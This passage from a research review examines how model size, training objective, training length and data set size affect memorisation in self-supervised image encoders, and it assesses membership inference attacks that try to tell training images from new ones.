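The appendix of *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* compares more model sizes. Wang and colleagues measured memorisation after every layer of four SimCLR encoders, again trained on CIFAR10. They used the version of the score that divides by the sum of the two losses, which avoids the problem with the range. The table gives the score after the last convolutional layer and, for three of the networks, also after average pooling, which condenses the output into the vector that a linear probe normally uses.

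| Backbone | Parameters | After last convolutional layer | After average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 1.6 million | 0.308 | – |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 0.295 ± 0.012 | 0.266 ± 0.009 |
| ResNet34 | 21 million | 0.313 ± 0.015 | 0.297 ± 0.009 |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 0.335 ± 0.013 | 0.328 ± 0.007 |

The scores rise with model size from ResNet18 to ResNet50. The pooled scores are the best evidence that size affects memorisation in the part of an encoder that people use, because their margins do not overlap and the difference between ResNet18 and ResNet50, 0.062, is large compared with those margins.

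The ResNet9 does not fit this trend, because it has about a seventh of the ResNet18's parameters but a slightly higher score. It also scores about as high as the ResNet34, which has 13 times as many parameters. An unusual choice of test images is unlikely to be the reason, because the ResNet9's average stayed between 0.307 and 0.314 when Wang and colleagues measured it on between 100 and 5,000 images. If the series starts at the ResNet9 instead of the ResNet18, the score rises by only 0.023 per tenfold increase in parameters up to the ResNet50, about half the slope in the first comparison.

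The ResNet9 is a simplified design with its own arrangement of layers, so it may not belong in the same series as the others. But excluding it for that reason means accepting that parameter count alone does not determine the score.

The step from ResNet34 to ResNet50 supports the same conclusion. It adds few parameters but raises the pooled score by 0.031, the same increase as the step from ResNet18 to ResNet34, which nearly doubles the parameter count. The déjà vu scores also split at this point, with ResNet50 in the higher group and ResNet34 in the lower. A ResNet50 therefore memorises more than a ResNet34 of nearly the same size on two different measures, applied to different training methods and data sets. The ResNet50's wider output is an obvious possible explanation, although the networks also differ in depth.

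Parameter count predicts memorisation even less well within a single network. Wang and colleagues found no correlation between a layer's parameter count and the memorisation it adds. In the ResNet9, for example, a convolutional layer with 18,496 parameters adds 0.026 to the memorisation score, and one with about 32 times as many (590,080) adds only 0.032.

A ResNet18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10 scores 0.315 in one of the two studies and 0.295 in the other. The studies use different formulas, which may fully explain the gap of 0.020, but that gap is nearly as large as the 0.024 between the ResNet18 and the ResNet50 in the first comparison. A size effect this small is therefore only meaningful within one experiment.

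### Accuracy predicts SSLMem better than size does

In the three-encoder comparison, linear-probe accuracy rises from 71% to 81% as SSLMem rises. The larger encoders therefore not only have more capacity to store details but have also learned their task better. If whatever improves learning also raises SSLMem, larger encoders might memorise more only because they learn more from the same training.

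Other encoders that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 help to separate the two, because they differ in training method as well as size. The table lists six of them by accuracy.

| Method and backbone | Parameters | Accuracy | SSLMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Tiny | about 5.5 million | 67.4% | 0.307 |
| SimCLR, ResNet18 | 11 million | 71.1% | 0.315 |
| DINO, ResNet50 | 25 million | 75.4% | 0.327 |
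| DINO, ViT-Tiny | about 5.5 million | 76.1% | 0.334 |
| SimCLR, ResNet50 | 25 million | 77.1% | 0.339 |
| SimCLR, Wide ResNet50 | 69 million | 81.2% | 0.350 |

The encoders rank in the same order by SSLMem as by accuracy. SSLMem has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.73 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Six encoders are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the differences are smaller than the error margins, but size clearly predicts SSLMem less well than accuracy does.

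The two DINO encoders share a training method but differ more than fourfold in size. The ResNet50 scores 0.007 lower than the other encoder, whereas the slope from the SimCLR comparison would put it about 0.03 higher. The 0.007 difference is within the margins, and the ResNet50 is also slightly less accurate. The same happens on ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues used a much larger transformer, ViT-Base, with about 86 million parameters. Trained with DINO, it scored 0.309, against 0.311 for the ResNet50, and the two encoders were almost equally accurate.

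A given difference in accuracy comes with a similar change in SSLMem, whatever causes the difference. SSLMem rises by about 0.0034 per percentage point of accuracy from the ResNet18 to the Wide ResNet50, and by about 0.0031 per point when a ViT-Tiny of the same size is trained with DINO instead of MAE. The ResNet9 also fits this pattern. Its accuracy was about 69 to 70%, close to the ResNet18's 71%, so one would expect the two to have similar SSLMem scores.

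Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 with SimCLR several times, changing only the augmentations. SSLMem ranged from 0.288 with random masking, where accuracy was 64%, to 0.326 with cropping and resizing, where accuracy was 75%. That range of 0.038 is slightly larger than the difference in SSLMem between the 11-million-parameter and 69-million-parameter encoders.

An experiment in Wang and colleagues' localisation study comes closer to controlling for accuracy. They compared MAE and DINO on ImageNet with a ViT-Base, and stopped training early where necessary to make the two encoders about equally accurate. At roughly 60% accuracy, MAE scored 0.271 and DINO 0.275. DINO reached 68% accuracy and scored 0.309 when trained in full. Matching the accuracies thus removed nearly all of the apparent difference between the methods.

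Neither study compared encoders of different sizes at equal accuracy. One way to do this would be to stop training a Wide ResNet50 when it reaches a ResNet18's accuracy, then compare their memorisation scores. A higher score for the larger network would show that capacity itself increases memorisation. Equal scores would suggest that larger encoders memorise more mainly because they learn better.

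This evidence does not show that memorisation is only a side effect of accuracy. SSLMem subtracts the alignment loss of a reference encoder of the same size. A larger reference encoder is also more accurate, so general improvements should largely cancel out. Late in training, SSLMem can also keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. Wang and colleagues argue instead that memorising unusual images makes the encoder more accurate on new ones. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among contrastive encoders, designs with better features leak more information about which images were in the training set. These results are all compatible with a common factor behind accuracy and memorisation, and they do not show how much size contributes on its own.

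### Most of the trained parameters are in the projector

The déjà vu comparison describes each network by the size of its backbone. But VICReg trains the backbone together with a projector of three fully connected layers, each with 8,192 outputs. In a fully connected layer, every input has its own connection to every output, so the parameter count is roughly the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For a ResNet50 or a ResNet101, which pass 2,048 numbers to the projector, this gives

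$$2{,}048\times 8{,}192 \;+\; 8{,}192\times 8{,}192 \;+\; 8{,}192\times 8{,}192 \;\approx\; 151\ \text{million}$$

The projector is therefore larger than any of the ResNet backbones. The next table shows the size of each network with the projector included, in millions of parameters. The ViT totals are based on the assumption that the projector takes the usual summary vector as its input.

| Backbone | Backbone | Projector | Total |
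|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | 138.4 | 149.6 |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 138.4 | 159.7 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 151.0 | 174.5 |
| ResNet101 | 42.5 | 151.0 | 193.5 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.5 | 135.8 | 141.3 |
| ViT-Large | 303.3 | 142.6 | 445.9 |

The ResNet101 backbone is 3.8 times the size of the ResNet18 backbone, but the whole network trained with it is only 1.3 times the size of the one trained with ResNet18. With 300,000 training photographs, even the ResNet18 version had about 500 parameters per photograph. None of these networks was small relative to its data, so the comparison can't show how much an encoder memorises when it has little spare capacity.

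The projector also matters because the size comparison measures memorisation at the projector's output, while a VICReg backbone on its own has a déjà vu score close to zero. The projector layers hold most of the parameters and also show most of the memorisation.

Backbone size must still have some influence, because the scores differed even though the projectors in the comparison were nearly identical. The projector receives only the backbone's output, and a larger backbone may pass on finer detail about a patch of water, which the projector can then link to a particular dam. If much of that link is stored in the projector's parameters, the developers remove it when they discard the projector.

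The published déjà vu trend has little direct relevance to someone who downloads a VICReg backbone, because it shows that larger backbones lead to more memorisation in layers that the user never receives.

In SimCLR, by contrast, the backbone has about the same déjà vu score as the projector, and Meehan and colleagues found dams again when they used only the backbone's representations of water. They attribute the difference to SimCLR's shallower projector, which has two layers instead of three. The projector is also far smaller, with layers of 2,048 and 256 outputs and about 4.7 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth of VICReg's. Any effect of size on memorisation in SimCLR's backbone would be present in the part of the model people use, but the déjà vu comparison of model sizes covers only VICReg.

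The evidence for SimCLR backbones comes from SSLMem, which Wang and colleagues measured directly at the backbone. Their layer-by-layer figures are consistent with SimCLR's projector adding little to memorisation. In the ResNet9, the score was 0.311 at the end of the backbone, and the projector added 0.008.

A VICReg backbone with a déjà vu score near zero can still be affected by its particular training images. VICReg's SSLMem score on ImageNet is as high as DINO's, so the backbone can align the views of a training photograph unusually well even when a crop of the photograph's background does not reveal the object. The SimCLR comparison does not show whether this alignment grows with model size in VICReg.

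In SimCLR backbones on CIFAR10, SSLMem rises modestly from ResNet18 upwards, most clearly in the pooled representation. Accuracy improves as well, and there is an exception at the small end of the size range. For the backbone, which is the part people use, these results support a narrower claim than "larger encoders memorise more".

### The training objective can matter more than size

The effect of size is easier to judge alongside the effect of the training objective, the loss that the network learns to reduce. Meehan and colleagues compared six objectives with the same ResNet101 backbone, including BYOL (a self-distillation method like DINO) and supervised training with labels.

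| Objective | Déjà vu score at the projector | Accuracy of the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg | 30.5 to 33.2 | 54.4 to 55.2% |

The highest déjà vu score at the projector is four times the lowest, and the training objective clearly affects the score more than backbone size does. Changing from SimCLR to VICReg with the same backbone roughly triples the score, while going from a ResNet50 to a ResNet101 nearly doubles the number of backbone parameters but makes little difference.

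Accuracy does not explain these differences in déjà vu score, although it does explain the differences in SSLMem. SimCLR, DINO, Barlow Twins and VICReg all have backbone accuracies between 54% and 56%, but their déjà vu scores range from 10 to over 30. BYOL is more accurate than all four and has the lowest déjà vu score in the table.

Projector size could be part of the reason, since VICReg's projector is so much larger than SimCLR's, but a large projector does not lead to a high déjà vu score under every objective. The supervised network had the same projector as VICReg, with well over 150 million parameters, plus an extra layer to predict the labels. It was therefore slightly larger than the VICReg network, yet it scored only 8.9, less than a third of VICReg's score. The comparison isn't perfect, because Meehan and colleagues took the supervised network's score from its label predictions,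 a different kind of output.

Meehan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some objectives lead to so much more memorisation than others. In 2025, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found part of the same pattern in public encoders, with VICReg and Barlow Twins memorising more than DINO.

This ranking does not hold for the backbone, where SimCLR scores higher than VICReg. A developer who chose SimCLR over VICReg because of the table above could end up with a backbone that reveals more about its pre-training data.

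The objective has a smaller effect on SSLMem. On CIFAR10, switching a ViT-Tiny from MAE to DINO raised the score by 0.027, about the increase expected from making an encoder four times as large at the slope of 0.044. On ImageNet, the gap between MAE and DINO for a ViT-Base was 0.038, equivalent to a sevenfold increase in size. By this measure, size and objective have effects of similar magnitude, and the difference between MAE and DINO nearly disappears at equal accuracy.

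### Encoders with hundreds of millions of parameters or more

The largest encoder with an SSLMem score in the size comparison has 69 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as DINOv3. If the score kept rising by 0.044 with each tenfold increase in parameters, an encoder with 7 billion parameters would score about 0.44.

That calculation leaves out the size of the training set. Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the model and the data set together, training DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion images, or roughly four parameters per image. The Wide ResNet50 trained on 45,000 images and had about 1,500 parameters per image. DINOv3 has far fewer parameters per image than any encoder in the comparison, including the ResNet9, which had about 37. Extrapolating from this ratio would predict less memorisation for DINOv3, whereas extrapolating from total parameters predicts more. The experiments cannot show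 which prediction is right, because each series kept its data set fixed and changed only the network.

Comparing model sizes within the DINOv2 or DINOv3 family would mix the effect of size with the effect of distillation, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) points out that only the largest model in each family was trained from scratch, while the Base and Large versions learned by distillation. A smaller model's behaviour on training images could therefore be inherited from the larger one.

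*Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports on a cleaner set of encoders, DINOv2 models of two sizes trained on ImageNet alone. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ViT-g about 1.1 billion. The larger model did no better at classifying images from their nearest neighbours. After three times as many training steps, it scored about 47.2% on matching corresponding points between pictures, against 47.3% for the ViT-L with the same patch size.

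The paper interprets its results as evidence that ViT-g overfits ImageNet, but they show only that the extra parameters did not help. This could happen without overfitting or memorisation if there was nothing more to learn from the data set.

These two models would still suit the experiment that is missing for the smaller encoders. One is almost four times the size of the other, but they were trained on the same data and are about equally accurate. Measuring SSLMem for both would show whether a larger encoder memorises more when it is no more accurate.

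## How do training length and data set size affect memorisation?

Encoders memorise more when they train for more epochs, and memorisation can keep increasing after their accuracy has stopped improving. The effect of data set size is less clear. With training fixed at 1,000 epochs, VICReg's déjà vu score is about the same for 100,000 images as for 500,000. But public encoders trained on all of ImageNet score lower than versions trained on 300,000 images. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict.

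### Memorisation grows with the number of epochs

Meehan and colleagues (2023) trained a VICReg encoder with a ResNet101 backbone on 300,000 photographs and tested copies saved during training. The déjà vu score rose from under 10% at 250 epochs to over 30% at 1,000. The memorised group grew to over 15% of the photographs, while the misrepresented group stayed about the same size, so chance does not explain the growth.

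These scores come from the projector, not the backbone. The 250-epoch encoder is a checkpoint from a longer run, so an encoder trained on a full 250-epoch schedule might score differently.

SSLMem follows a similar trend in the backbone. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tracked a small MAE encoder as it trained on CIFAR10. Its training loss and linear-probe accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs, but SSLMem kept rising, especially for the 10% most memorised images, so better learning probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

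They also published scores for ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR10 for different lengths of time, with and without labels:

| Training | Epochs | SSLMem | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 100 | 0.314 ± 0.011 | 69.1% |
| DINO | 300 | 0.327 ± 0.009 | 75.4% |
| With labels | 10 | 0.327 ± 0.014 | 75.2% |
| With labels | 100 | 0.398 ± 0.010 | 90.1% |

Tripling DINO's training raised SSLMem by 0.013, about the same as doubling the number of parameters in the SimCLR comparison. The increase is within the error margins, and accuracy rose too, so this pair of encoders is weaker evidence than the MAE run. (The exact training length is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give the same DINO figures for its standard CIFAR10 setting of 600 epochs.)

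Ten epochs of training with labels produced as much memorisation as 300 epochs of DINO, so epoch counts are of little use for comparing memorisation between training methods.

### Why standard quality checks miss the change

Developers usually monitor the training loss and a linear probe's accuracy. In the VICReg run, the gap between the probe's accuracy on training images and on new images changed by only a few percentage points after 250 epochs, while the déjà vu score tripled.

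The probe does not detect the change because it classifies whole photographs, where the object is visible and a memorised link between background and object helps very little. The déjà vu test hides the object, so the same link can determine the answer.

The probe can also overfit independently of the encoder. It has about 2 million weights when the representation has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 categories. If it trains on the same photographs as the encoder, it has about 20 weights per photograph with 100,000 photographs and 4 with 500,000. More photographs should therefore narrow the train-test gap even if the encoder memorises just as much. Meehan and colleagues found that the gap shrank by more than half over this range, while the déjà vu score barely changed.

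Accuracy on new images is even less informative about memorisation, since the encoder cannot have memorised images it never trained on. It would reflect memorisation only if storing details of the training images made the encoder's general features worse.

The training loss is an average over the training images, so it can hide a change that affects only some of them. If longer training lowered the loss by 5% on a tenth of the images and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.5%, which would be hard to see on a graph. MAE's loss also differs from SSLMem because it compares the decoder's pixels with the original image, while SSLMem compares representations.

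Unlike these checks, SSLMem uses a reference encoder, so it can rise when only the reference encoder changes. Suppose the target encoder's alignment loss on a set of images stays at 0.20, while the reference encoder's rises from 0.40 to 0.50 as that encoder specialises in its own training images. The difference between the two losses grows from 0.20 to 0.30. The published MAE curve does not show how much of the increase came from each encoder, or from a change in the range that Wang and colleagues divide by.

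A developer who watches only loss and accuracy therefore can't tell when further training mostly adds memorisation. Zhu, Zha and colleagues found in *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (2025) that stopping early makes training images harder to identify, but *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) notes that it can reduce performance on later tasks.

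### Fine-tuning lowers the score only briefly

Developers often fine-tune an encoder, which means training it further for a particular task, usually with labels. Meehan and colleagues tested whether this removes memorisation. They took a VICReg encoder trained for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it for 20 more to classify the same photographs. The déjà vu score fell sharply in the first few epochs while accuracy on new photographs rose. The score began to climb after 5 epochs and was almost back to its original level by epoch 20.

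One possible reason is that fine-tuning created new memorisation. If the network trains on random crops paired with the right label, some crops contain only background, so it can learn which background goes with which label. Another possible reason is that the old links survived in the parameters and became detectable again.

Meehan and colleagues' comparison of training objectives gives some support to the second explanation. A network trained with labels from the start for 1,000 epochs had a déjà vu score of only 8.9, so 15 epochs of training with labels are unlikely to have produced the whole rebound. This evidence is indirect, because a network that starts from a pre-trained encoder may memorise faster than one that starts from random parameters.

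The result applies to fine-tuning on the pre-training images. Someone who downloads an encoder would normally fine-tune it on other images. The score might then stay low, but the experiment did not test this.

### More images at a fixed number of epochs

Meehan and colleagues also trained VICReg encoders for 1,000 epochs each on sets of 100,000 to 500,000 photographs. The déjà vu score stayed roughly constant across these set sizes.

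When the number of epochs is fixed, the network processes each photograph equally often regardless of data set size, but it trains for longer on a larger set. With batches of 1,024 photographs, 1,000 epochs take about 98,000 parameter updates for the smallest set and 488,000, about five times as many, for the largest.

The two VICReg experiments together suggest that the number of passes over each photograph matters more than the total:

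| Photographs | Epochs | Photographs processed in total | Déjà vu score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 250 | 75 million | under 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 million | about 30% |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 300 million | over 30% |

The first two encoders had similar amounts of training, but the one that saw each photograph four times as often had a memorisation score at least three times as high. The third had three times as much training as the second, with the same number of repeats, and scored about the same. For a fixed amount of training, using more images should therefore reduce memorisation.

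Training length and data set size also affect memorisation in diffusion models, which generate images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time at which memorisation begins grows in proportion to the number of training images. With a fixed batch size, this means that memorisation begins after the same number of passes over each image, whatever the size of the data set. The paper also found that overfitting disappears, however long training lasts, once the data set exceeds a threshold that depends on the model.

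Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR10 with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The number of epochs needed to get 95% of the labels right closely followed

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of images. With a fixed batch size, $a$ was about 35 and $b$ about 75,000. The formula gives 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Adding images therefore did not increase the number of passes needed, and for small sets it reduced it. But larger sets did require wider networks.

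Both studies suggest that a larger data set has little effect on memorisation at a fixed number of passes, as long as the network has spare capacity, though neither study trained self-supervised encoders. The VICReg networks had plenty of spare capacity, with about 390 parameters per photograph even for the largest set, including the projector's parameters.

The flat result is a little less certain because of how Meehan and colleagues built the larger training sets. The test needs photographs with boxes around the objects, and there were only enough to put about 228,000 in each encoder's set. The rest came from a shared pool of about 325,000, so the target and reference encoders must have had at least 219,000 photographs in common when each trained on 500,000. The tested photographs were never shared, but the reference encoders for large and small sets differed in their overlap with the target's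 data as well as in the amount of data. If the shared photographs made the reference encoder's inferences more like the target's, memorisation could have increased slightly without raising the scores.

### SSLMem scores for different data sets

Comparing different data sets is a poor substitute for changing the size of one, because their content also differs. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders with a ResNet50 backbone on four data sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and STL10, which contains objects and animals.

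| Data set | Images | Epochs | SSLMem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50,000 | 600 | 0.357 | 82.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 600 | 0.339 | 77.1% |
| STL10 | 50,000 | 600 | 0.321 | 74.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 100,000 | 300 | 0.301 | 66.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that scores are higher on CIFAR10 than on ImageNet partly because CIFAR10 has fewer images. But the ImageNet encoder also trained for half as many epochs, on larger and more varied pictures. The SVHN and STL10 encoders trained on the same number of images for the same number of epochs, yet their scores differ by 0.036, almost as much as those of CIFAR10 and ImageNet (0.038). Differences in content could therefore account for the whole gap between CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The scores also follow accuracy, as they did in the comparison of model sizes.

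### Public encoders trained on all of ImageNet

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used their one-model déjà vu test on public versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which were trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. All three scored lower than encoders trained with the same methods on 300,000 photographs.

They suggest that this is because the public encoders trained on more data and so generalise better. They point out that the rate of déjà vu memorisation cannot exceed the generalisation error of the predictor that infers the object from the background. A larger data set should lower this limit, but that does not necessarily lower the rate itself. A small generalisation error on this task also means that the encoder does about as well on new backgrounds as on those in its training set, which is close to saying that it memorises little.

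The result is compatible with the flat scores for VICReg because the two studies cover different ranges of data set size. Memorisation could stay constant up to 500,000 photographs and then decline at some point before 1.28 million, as the network's spare capacity per photograph shrinks.

The studies also use different reference models. Meehan and colleagues trained a new reference encoder for every data set size, so the reference improved along with the target. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared all the encoders with classifiers trained on 300,000 photographs. Those classifiers may miss correlations that an encoder trained on four times as many photographs finds, which should make the public encoders' scores too high. Those scores were still lower, so the choice of reference probably doesn't explain the decline.

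A more serious complication is that the public encoders had trained on the labelled photographs used to identify the hidden object, because these also come from ImageNet. The 300,000-photograph encoders had not seen them before. This difference may have changed which photographs were closest to a background crop, and could have lowered or raised the score.

The training settings may also differ, because the public encoders came from their developers' own runs. If the public VICReg and Barlow Twins encoders followed their published recipes, they trained for 1,000 epochs, so fewer passes over the data cannot explain their lower scores, but differences in batch size, learning rate or backbone might. The finding is good evidence that these public encoders memorise less than the smaller-scale experiments suggest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data set size.

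### From millions to hundreds of millions of examples

A cleaner experiment uses CLIP, which trains on image-caption pairs. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) trained the same network on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs, always for 32 epochs. Members (pairs in the training set) and non-members came from the same collection. On average, images and their captions were more similar for members than for non-members, but this gap shrank roughly in proportion as the data set grew. An attack based on the gap ranked a random member above a random non-member 94% of the time with the smallest data set, but only 51% of the time with more data, barely better than guessing.

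Here, memorisation by this measure fell steeply even though the number of epochs was fixed. Gomez derives an upper bound on the gap:

$$\Delta_N \le \frac{2\eta T L}{\tau N}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $T$ the number of epochs, $\eta$ the size of each update, $\tau$ the temperature, and $L$ a limit on how strongly the similarity responds to changes in the parameters. The derivation assumes one update per epoch, computed from the whole data set, so each pair contributes $1/N$ of the update.

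The actual runs used batches of 8,192, so each pair contributes 1/8,192 of one update per epoch, whatever the size of the data set. Gomez argues that the bound still holds up to constant factors, but the number of updates per epoch grows with $N$, which cancels the $1/N$. The measured decline is well supported, but it needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is limited capacity. CLIP's image encoder in this experiment, a ViT-Base with about 86 million parameters, has over 20 parameters per training pair in the smallest run and about 0.2 in the largest. Another possible explanation is that the network forgets a pair between its appearances, which are about 490 updates apart in the smallest run and 49,000 in the largest. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* that a language model gradually loses the benefit of having trained on a text as it trains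 on others.

A 2025 experiment appears to show a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues trained one pair of CLIP models for a single epoch on about 7 million image-caption pairs and another for 100 epochs on 70,000, so both processed the same total number of examples. The average CLIPMem score was 0.425 after one epoch and 0.438 after 100.

CLIPMem's scaling may hide a larger difference. Like SSLMem, CLIPMem divides raw scores by their range. If the raw scores average 0.30 with a range of 0.70, the result is 0.43. If every raw score falls to a tenth of its value, the average is 0.03 and the range is 0.07, so the result is still 0.43. Gomez's unscaled gap would show such a proportional decline, but CLIPMem would not.

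The models also trained on different collections. The 7 million pairs came from YFCC100M, where many captions describe the picture poorly, and the 70,000 came from COCO, where people wrote the captions to describe the pictures. CLIP tends to memorise pairs with poor captions, so these may have raised the YFCC100M score. The experiment does not show that one pass leads to as much memorisation as a hundred.

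### When model size, data and passes change together

Developers of large encoders change model size, data set size and training length at once. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) gives the size of the DINOv2 data set as 142 million images, which works out to about 8 parameters per image for the largest DINOv2 model. The ratio for DINOv3 is about half that, because the data set grew twelvefold and the model only sixfold.

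DINOv3 must also have been trained with far fewer passes over its data than the VICReg models. Processing its 1.7 billion images 1,000 times each would take 1.7 trillion image presentations, over 5,000 times as many as in the VICReg run on 300,000 photographs. Fewer passes are another reason to expect DINOv3 to memorise less despite its size, but there are no published déjà vu or SSLMem scores to test this.

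For smaller encoders, Meehan and colleagues compared VICReg networks of different sizes and training lengths, but all the networks were trained on 300,000 photographs.

No published experiment has varied model size and data set size together for image encoders, so it is unknown whether a larger network keeps memorising at data set sizes where a smaller one has stopped. Large and small encoders also haven't been compared after only a few passes over the data. The effect of size could be much stronger after so few passes, as it is in language models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), after six passes, models of up to 13 billion parameters had memorised under 1% of the test documents on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%.

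Average scores could also be misleading for very large data sets, because some images may occur many times. If a data set contains 100 copies of an image, the encoder trains on that image 100 times in a single epoch, so it could memorise it while hardly memorising most of the others.

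## Can outsiders tell training images from new ones?

Outsiders can often tell training images from new ones if the encoder trained for hundreds of epochs on a small data set. In experiments with tens of thousands of training images or fewer, attacks are right up to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies that compared encoder sizes found that attacks mostly work better on larger encoders. For public encoders trained on millions of images, there is little good evidence that anyone can identify single training images, although some tests of whole data sets appear to work.

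A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing whether a given example was in the training set. SSLMem and the two-model déjà vu test compare two encoders with known differences in their training data, but an attacker has only the released encoder, or access to its outputs through a paid service. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) presented the first such attack on contrastive image encoders and describes uses for both data owners and attackers. People who post pictures online could check whether a company trained on their pictures without permission, and a hospital could find out which medical images other hospitals contributed to a shared encoder.

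### What 91% accuracy means

Researchers usually test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. They may also report recall (also called the true-positive rate), the share of members that the attack finds, and precision, the share of its "member" answers that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack labels as members.

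In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attack had an accuracy of 91.4%, a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 93.5%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. If someone ran this attack on 10,000 pictures, of which only 100 were in the training set, it would flag about 94 of the training images, but also about 1,000 of the other 9,900 pictures. Only about 8% of the pictures it flagged would be training images.

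A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The researcher raises the attack's threshold until it mislabels only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%, and measures what share of members it still finds. Unlike accuracy, this shows whether the attack can identify at least some training images with near certainty.

### What the attacks look for

An attacker doesn't know which images the target encoder trained on, and so has no labelled examples to learn from. The usual solution is to train a second encoder, called a shadow encoder, on other images. Because the attacker knows which images the shadow encoder trained on, they can learn what distinguishes those images from new ones and apply the same rule to the target.

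In **EncoderMI**, the attacker makes 10 random augmentations of an image, computes their representations and compares every pair, which gives 45 similarity scores. A small neural network, trained on scores from the shadow encoder, then classifies the image as a member or non-member of the training set. Liu and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 encoders trained for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 images with MoCo, a contrastive method whose first version takes its negatives from a stored queue of earlier outputs.

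| Training images from | Attacker knows the data type, architecture and training method | Attacker knows none of these |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| STL10 | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.5% | 88.7% |

The attack loses only 5 to 8 percentage points without this knowledge. But even then, the shadow encoder was trained on as many images as the target and for as many epochs. That is a much closer match than an outsider could expect with a commercial encoder. The training sets were also tiny, and Liu and colleagues found that the attack works better on smaller training sets.

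**Reconstruction error** is the signal for masked encoders such as MAE. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, tried a version of EncoderMI on such encoders and got accuracies of only 50% to 51%. SSLMem does detect memorisation in MAE, probably because its reference encoder shows which images are easy, whereas an attacker with one encoder cannot tell an easy image from a memorised one.

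Their own attack imitates the training task. The attacker trains a shadow encoder and decoder, connects the shadow decoder to the target encoder, and adjusts the decoder until the two work together. The attacker then hides 75% of an image and measures the reconstruction error. If the error is below a threshold learned from the shadow encoder, the attacker labels the image as part of the training set. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 89% on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (similar to CIFAR10 but with 100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet. The attack requires access to the encoder itself, not just its outputs.

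PartCrop, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, crops parts out of an image and compares their representations, because encoders tend to respond more strongly to parts of images they trained on. Sun and colleagues describe it as an extension of EncoderMI. Liu and colleagues had tried a simpler comparison in 2021. They cut each image into nine patches and compared the central patch with the other eight, which gave accuracies of 65% to 69%.

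**The feature vector** can also reveal membership. In 2025, Sun and colleagues attacked encoders that had trained for 2,000 epochs on 20,000 images with three successive versions of MoCo. One of their attacks feeds the vector into a small neural network. Another, called LpLA, uses only the vector's length, which by default is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It fits one bell curve to the vector lengths of known members and another to those of known non-members, then labels a new image according to which curve makes its length more likely. In a ResNet50 trained with the second version of MoCo, members had shorter vectors than non-members on average.

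For a ResNet50 trained with MoCo v3, LpLA correctly classified 91% of images as training images or new ones on CIFAR10, 97% on CIFAR100 and 98% on Tiny ImageNet. It needs no shadow encoder, but the attacker starts out knowing 2,000 of the training images, a tenth of the training set. Accuracy falls when the attacker knows fewer, although less for LpLA than for the other attacks.

Sun and colleagues are the only one of these three groups to report true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it remains unclear from their figures how confidently these attacks can identify any single training image. Using EncoderMI against a ResNet18 trained with MoCo v3, they report a recall of 75.5% and a precision of 74.4%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 26%. Randomly keeping one in 260 of the attack's "member" answers would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 0.29%,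 which is the true-positive rate they published. All 18 values in their comparison of ResNet18 and ViT-Small match this calculation almost exactly. The values therefore add nothing to the precision figures, and a properly chosen strict threshold might find many more members.

### The same attack at 91% and at 50%

Liu and colleagues got their 91% on CIFAR10 by attacking the first version of MoCo. When Sun and colleagues used EncoderMI against the same version of MoCo on the same dataset, the attack was 49.4% accurate, no better than guessing. Their encoder was a ResNet50 rather than a ResNet18, and it was trained for longer. Both differences should have made the attack easier.

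The two experiments also differ in that Sun and colleagues used twice as many training images, a shorter queue of negatives, and an attack trained on known members instead of a shadow encoder. They don't discuss the discrepancy, and none of these differences obviously explains a fall from 91% to chance. Attack accuracies from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing encoders.

### Does success rise with the number of parameters?

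Comparisons within a study are more reliable. The table shows what each study found when it changed the encoder or the training length.

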